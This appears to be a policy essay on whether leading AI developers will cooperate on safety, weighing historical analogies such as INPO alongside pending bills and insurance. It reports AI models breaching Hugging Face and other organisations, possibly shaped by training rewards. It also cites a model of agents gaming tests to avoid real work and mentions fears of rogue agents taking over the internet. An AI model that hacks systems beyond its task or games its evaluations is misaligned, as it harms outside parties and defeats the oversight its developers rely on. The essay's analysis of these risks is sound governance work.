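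The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. OpenAI's investigation found that rewards during training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the breach, so the limit could push companies toward the kind of training that may have contributed to it. Companies could close the gap by adding tests of hacking or research ability, but they would have more to argue about with each added test.

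The exchange is still notable because two competitors publicly discussed how to measure a common limit, and one supplied data. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A shared measure would be part of that verification. But by early December, no company had accepted a limit, and an agreement would still face the antitrust problem.

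### The case against letting the companies decide

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation at a conference in Amsterdam, as Stan reports. The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a fuller argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that a handful of companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf wants people to take Amodei's warnings seriously and, for that reason, to stop trusting him with so much power.

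The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was harsher, saying Amodei was arguing for an end to openly available models and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Trent thinks Anthropic uses talk of catastrophe as marketing. 李 reported a less personal criticism from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said companies and governments sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution without solving the problem.

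The companies can reply that they asked for government involvement first. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, argued that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" must ultimately decide the rules. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November, sets out five parts of such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development, and a wider rule on pace.

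Amodei also defends acting before any law exists. He calls this a "race to the top" and gives hiring as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This would give rivals a reason to improve without an agreement or a disaster. But Amodei gives no figures, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise shows that competition can also weaken safety commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

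Anthropic's work with outside evaluators, which had begun by November, is a stronger answer to Karpf because it lets someone other than the company see what the company is doing. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could end it. A law or a contract among rivals would make it harder for any of them to dismiss the evaluators after an unwelcome finding.

### Why the companies moved when they did

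Unless Hassabis had private information, his proposal for a standards body was not a response to the breach. He proposed the body, modelled on FINRA and led by the United States, on July 14, two days before Hugging Face said anything about the breach in public. The intrusion had already happened by then, over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But even on July 16, Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible (Willison, 2026).

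Faster progress explains the early proposals better. In early June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. By then, Anthropic's own model was contributing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared AI development to driving a car with a "gas pedal" and no brake. Faster progress raises the danger for everyone, which is a reason to cooperate, but it also raises the reward for winning. It can therefore explain why the companies wanted a way to slow down, but not why competitors who had wanted one in June began discussing it together later in the summer.

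The breach fits that second step fairly well. On September 15 OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, which puts the start in August or perhaps late July, after OpenAI's admission. Amodei named the breach as one of his two reasons, and OpenAI delayed a valuable product. But a proposal made in mid-July might have led to talks in August anyway. The dates are consistent with the breach having sped up cooperation, but they don't rule out that it made little difference.

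Coxon's resignation came too late to have started the talks. It may have affected when the companies spoke about them, because it set off what Berkowitz calls "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" in the week of Amodei's essay. Berkowitz does not think the essay was necessarily a direct response to the resignation. The resignation may also have made the White House more eager to have something to sign by the end of the month.

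AI developers' fear of the law had been growing since before the breach. OpenAI published its June blueprint the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The government was also already restricting products. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules governing these restrictions. A company in that position may want regulation if it is predictable. With agreed tests, it would know in advance what a model has to pass.

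This explains why the three companies continued after the draft order stalled. Fear of regulation alone does not, because companies that only wanted to prevent a law should have relaxed at that point. They may have continued because the White House had told them that their own agreement had to come first. Fear of regulation better explains why Meta and Nvidia, which both opposed new rules, signed a voluntary accord. The Accord, like the commitments of 2023, followed a government's timetable more than the companies' own.

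Anthropic's coming share sale could have influenced Amodei. A company about to sell shares has reason to look responsible, and a slowdown that binds everyone would protect a leader's position. But a promise to slow down could also worry investors who are paying for growth. This explanation fits Google less well, since its shares have traded publicly since 2004 and its AI chief made the first public proposal. It also does not explain why Altman agreed when, in Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, because the company in second place loses most if everyone stops where they are. Anthropic and OpenAI might still both gain at the expense of smaller competitors, though the plan to leave Meta and many open developers out of the first assessments makes that motive less obvious.

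Employees also pressed for a slower pace. In a letter published in late July, staff at several AI companies said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. AI companies have reason to listen to their researchers even without an accident, because they compete for only a few thousand of them.

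If the Authority opened by April 2027, the AI developers would match the nine months that nuclear operators took to found INPO. But all the eligible American utilities had joined INPO by the end of its first year. The Authority's three founders had not yet decided who its members would be or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

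## Whether the historical conditions hold for AI developers

The argument that AI developers will come to cooperate as closely as nuclear operators do depends on six premises:

1. Developers share a reputation, so one firm's accident costs the others.
2. They are few, and each can see what the others are doing.
3. Someone can punish a firm that cheats.
4. A regulator or an insurer stands behind the agreement.
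5. A firm gains only a limited amount by breaking ranks.
6. People will see any disaster and trace it to a developer, and the industry will survive it.

American nuclear operators met most of these conditions by 1980.

### Comparing AI with older industries

Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulators' documents, incident statistics and case histories. From these they make five recommendations for AI industry bodies and two for regulators, and conclude that voluntary schemes can use developers' own expertise to address new risks. But they chose two industries in which joint bodies had been key to improving safety. A new body can learn from these cases what to copy, but it would learn more about how it might fail from offshore oil and Responsible Care.

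Other writers doubt that such comparisons help at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that people still disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

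One reviewed work examines the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Smaller AI developers could raise the same objection to standards written by the three leading companies.

Hatz's defence works better for warnings than for forecasts, because a forecast requires the cases to be alike. They clearly differ in how hard safety is to audit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI changes so fast that what auditors must assess before a model's release keeps changing, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, had run reactors themselves and knew what a good plant looked like.

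### When a rival's accident sends customers your way

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt every developer, so each has an interest in the others' safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but concedes that there was no evidence on this point because no such accident had happened. The Hugging Face breach has since provided a little evidence, some supporting the argument and some against it.

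Much of the immediate cost fell on OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was spending millions on the episode, and that its handling of it could affect the price of its planned share listing. Anthropic also got bad publicity when it revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). But those breaches were Anthropic's own accidents, so the publicity is poor evidence that OpenAI's accident hurt Anthropic. The clearest effect on rivals was political, because the bills that followed would apply to every leading developer.

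Some competitors gained from OpenAI's accident, which in effect advertised their products. Hugging Face's analysts switched to a Chinese model because the guardrails on commercial models hindered their work, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. Platformer reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools.

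In the five-firm example, an agreement is worth signing only if an accident at one firm costs each rival more than 25. Suppose tighter rules and lost trust would cost a rival 30, but the rival would also win customers worth 20 from the firm that had the accident. The net spillover would be 10, too little to justify the agreement. If no customers switched, the spillover would be 30 and the agreement would be worth signing.

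OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in July, so nobody could use their share prices to measure whether one company's failure helps or hurts the other. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) provides indirect evidence. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out that month, the largest reported losses were at other Chinese AI companies. If investors think a rival's success takes business from its closest competitors, they may also think its failure returns some of that business. One AI developer's failure therefore seems more likely to hurt the others politically than commercially, which gives them a stronger motive to agree on rules than to police one another.

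### A small group that cannot see inside one another

Three companies are planning the Standards Authority and six signed the White House Accord, so the number of firms is no obstacle to cooperation. It is harder for firms to observe one another's safety problems, since OpenAI's competitors had no way of knowing about its early warning signs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI development can be monitored, even though its product is software, because training requires so much electricity and so many chips. If past trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will use about 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of advanced chips. A company can't easily hide a site that large, so rivals could probably tell from outside if it stopped building, but not whether it had skipped a safety test.

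Outside evaluators like those Anthropic has let in could fill that gap, and Amodei notes that the Accord encourages similar steps across the industry. This premise held only in part in December 2026, but it would largely hold if every leading developer let in evaluators and allowed them to report to the other developers.

### Who would punish a cheat?

On July 24, executives at other AI companies publicly called on OpenAI to release more details of the breach (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a technical report a month later. The pressure may have helped, but the companies had no joint body that could fine OpenAI, suspend it or order it to stop testing.

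Customers are unlikely to pressure AI developers to improve safety. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* observes that a rogue model might attack an outside company without hurting its developer or the person using it. Customers would then have little reason to switch to another developer.

Suppliers might have more power, because AI developers depend on a few sellers of chips and computing capacity, much as chemical distributors depended on the large chemical makers. But several of those sellers also make AI models, and a joint refusal to supply a competitor would invite an antitrust suit. This premise is the weakest of the six unless a government or an insurer imposes the penalty.

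### Three bills and a reluctant insurance market

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the differences:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
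| Main power | Binding standards and the power to block a release | A licence before any release | The power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| Limits on pace | Yes, on growth in abilities or in the resources used | None described | None described |
| Support | Both parties, with one Republican | A Democratic senator | A Democratic representative |

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. Of the three, it would do the most to make an agreement among rivals enforceable, because the government could order every company to keep to the same pace. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027.

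SAFE was still a discussion draft, and Congress had a poor record of passing AI bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the odds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. So developers had a regulator of sorts, but its rules were not settled.

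Insurers are further from doing for AI developers what they did for mill owners and reactors. They are pulling back from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Trout wants a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that they own together. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, each would have a reason to inspect the others. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. If rogue agents did $200 billion of damage, which is within the range Amodei fears, commercial insurance would pay for at most about a tenth of it.

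Nuclear history also suggests that shared liability is not enough to make rivals cooperate on safety. Trout points out that from 1975 American law required reactor owners to help pay for one another's accidents, yet they created neither a mutual insurer to cover these payments nor an inspection body until after Three Mile Island. Trout attributes the delay to owners having to pay only after an accident, but the small size of the payments may explain it equally well. Either way, a mutual insurer for AI would need to charge substantial premiums in advance and raise them when an inspector finds a problem.

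### How much time a slowdown can buy

In July, downloadable models were widely seen as three to six months behind the best closed ones (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Users can sometimes remove the safeguards from downloadable models. Some of the leading ones are made by Chinese companies, which are outside the planned Authority.

Suppose the American leaders are four months ahead and agree to work at half speed while everyone else continues as before. The others catch up after eight months. By then the leaders have made four months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has given them four extra months for safety research. If they work at three-quarter speed instead, the others take sixteen months to catch up, but the leaders make twelve months' worth of progress and again gain four. The total gain always equals the lead, and the size of the slowdown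 only changes how long the agreement lasts. With a lead of three to six months, the companies cannot gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for without losing first place.

This assumes that the followers don't slow down as well. They might, because some learn from the leaders' models and American export controls limit their chip supply. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an understanding with China on safety. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

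Losing first place may also hurt a developer less than it seems. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that free models shift profits within the industry more than they eliminate them. Customers stay with a company because switching is inconvenient, because its AI comes bundled with other products, or because they trust its contracts. A developer that falls slightly behind can therefore keep much of its business.

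Anthropic has tested this in a small way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. Investors evidently did not panic, though a single morning of trading proves little.

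Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic is accepting between a sixth and a quarter of that delay itself. The difference roughly measures how much longer a company will wait when its competitors have to wait too. But if companies believe that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything, the reward for breaking a pause has no obvious limit, and a voluntary pause is unlikely according to the race models.

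### Seeing the accident and knowing whose it was

Hugging Face detected the July attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI publicly revealed the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Perrigo adds that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days. A company with more to hide might have said nothing, and if the attacker had been a downloaded model running on rented computers, there might have been no developer able to admit responsibility.

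The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Some of the harms people fear from AI fit that description. Others, such as a collapse of the power grid, would be obvious, but investigators might take months to establish the cause. The disasters at Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Macondo, by contrast, could each be traced to a specific site.

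Each of the earlier industries survived its worst accident, but no one can guarantee that the AI industry, or the rest of us, will be able to respond after the first great AI disaster. If AI developers wait for a disaster before they cooperate, they are betting that it will be moderate enough to allow a response.

### Do warning shots work?

Those who expect a warning shot to make action possible can cite some quick government responses. Within five months of Chernobyl, countries had agreed on two treaties about reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another afterwards. Scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the chemicals responsible in 1987. In both cases the groundwork existed, since an international atomic agency could draft the treaties and negotiators had been discussing ozone for years. Hashim and colleagues see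 something similar in AI, where vague calls for action turned into detailed bills within a few months.

Sceptics think people will ignore the warning, and the older industries offer plenty of support for this view. Operators had seen the same kind of valve fail eleven times before Three Mile Island, and garment factories kept burning before Rana Plaza. In Tan's model, even firms that take the warning seriously may carry on, because the danger doesn't change what each would lose by coming second.

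Another worry is that people will draw the wrong lesson from a disaster, or conflicting ones. Many safety advocates took the Hugging Face breach as a sign of worse attacks to come once downloadable models caught up. Yet within days of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter urging the government not to ban such models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. The signatories had a point, because the victim had needed an open model to defend itself. But the episode shows that the same incident can strengthen opposite sides of an argument, particularly when each side has a commercial interest in it.

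The warning may also come too late. If Amodei's September forecast is right, rogue agents could take over the internet before most of SAFE took effect, even if Congress had passed it the day he made the forecast.

The evidence so far favours a modest version of the optimists' view. The breach probably helped people who already had a plan for a standards body, but it did little to change the minds of those with other plans.

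### Raising standards by imitation

In Amodei's "race to the top", companies copy rivals' safe practices because those practices attract recruits, which would make the companies safer without a disaster or an agreement. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because no one directs it centrally.

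Some evidence suggests that AI developers imitate each other on safety. OpenAI promised outside evaluators better access on the same day that Anthropic did. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Imitation avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company decides for itself.

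Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field. By calling for a slowdown, he also concedes that competing on safety is no longer enough. Imitation seems likely to work best for practices that, unlike slowing down, attract staff or customers with little sacrifice.

Anthropic's conduct has also drawn criticism. In October, Politico published a draft law that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous release even harder to stop. Amodei's November proposals were stronger, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, said they met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

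In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models the related question of whether market prices can restrain AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. In the model, an AI agent splits its computing power between useful work and a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When agents do less useful work, wages fall and each remaining unit of useful work earns more, which draws agents back to it. But effort spent on the unwanted task also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. That loss would reduce profits but not test scores, so agents have less reason to do useful work as the risk grows.

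In Pinter's model, when all firms spend more on checking their AI agents, wages rise and partly cancel the benefit. People can be better off if firms jointly shift a small amount of money from computing power to checking. Firms therefore have something to gain from coordinating that they may not get from imitating one another. However, Pinter took the model's numbers from guesses made by AI systems, and these implied that the problem is small for now.

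### Two predictions

AI developers meet only some of the historical conditions. There are few leading developers, and political consequences for one affect the others. But each can see little of what the others do internally, they have no way to punish a company that breaks an agreement, and a regulator is only beginning to take shape. Competitors outside any agreement are only a few months behind.

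Unless something worse than the July breach happens, these conditions suggest that cooperation will increase but remain shallow. The Authority will probably open in 2027, share incident reports and agree on how to test models. It will probably not expel or fine a leading member, and the companies will not accept a joint limit on pace that outsiders can verify. Congress is harder to predict, because the new majority could pass a law without waiting for an accident.

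A graver event needs to be defined before it happens, and a reasonable definition is an accident or attack in which an AI system kills at least ten people or does at least $1 billion of damage, and which the public blames on AI within a month. The response will probably depend on whose system it was. If investigators trace it to a leading American developer, the others will probably accept shared inspectors within about nine months, the time it took to found INPO, and Congress will probably pass some version of an existing bill, which would provide the penalties. If they trace it to a downloaded or foreign model, the companies will more likely split over whether to restrict such models, much as clothing brands split over the Accord in Bangladesh.

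Several dated signs would test the first prediction, provided that no graver event comes first:

| By | Sign | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2027 | The six Accord companies adopt the same minimum standards | Cooperation is already going further than the Accord requires |
| June 30, 2027 | The Authority has not opened | Even shallow cooperation needs a stronger push than the breach gave |
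| June 30, 2027 | OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period like Anthropic's | Imitation can affect pace, as Amodei hopes |
| December 31, 2027 | The Authority has publicly penalised a leading developer | Rivals can punish one another without a disaster |
| December 31, 2027 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accepted a common limit on pace, with outside checks | The prediction of shallow cooperation was wrong |

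The next serious accident at OpenAI will also allow a better test of shared reputation, because Anthropic now has a share price. Researchers could repeat Barnett and King's test by measuring how that price responds. A fall would suggest that investors judge the two companies together, while a rise would suggest that they expect Anthropic to gain customers from OpenAI.

The second prediction is wrong if a more serious event is traced to a leading American developer and its rivals are still only exchanging reports a year later.
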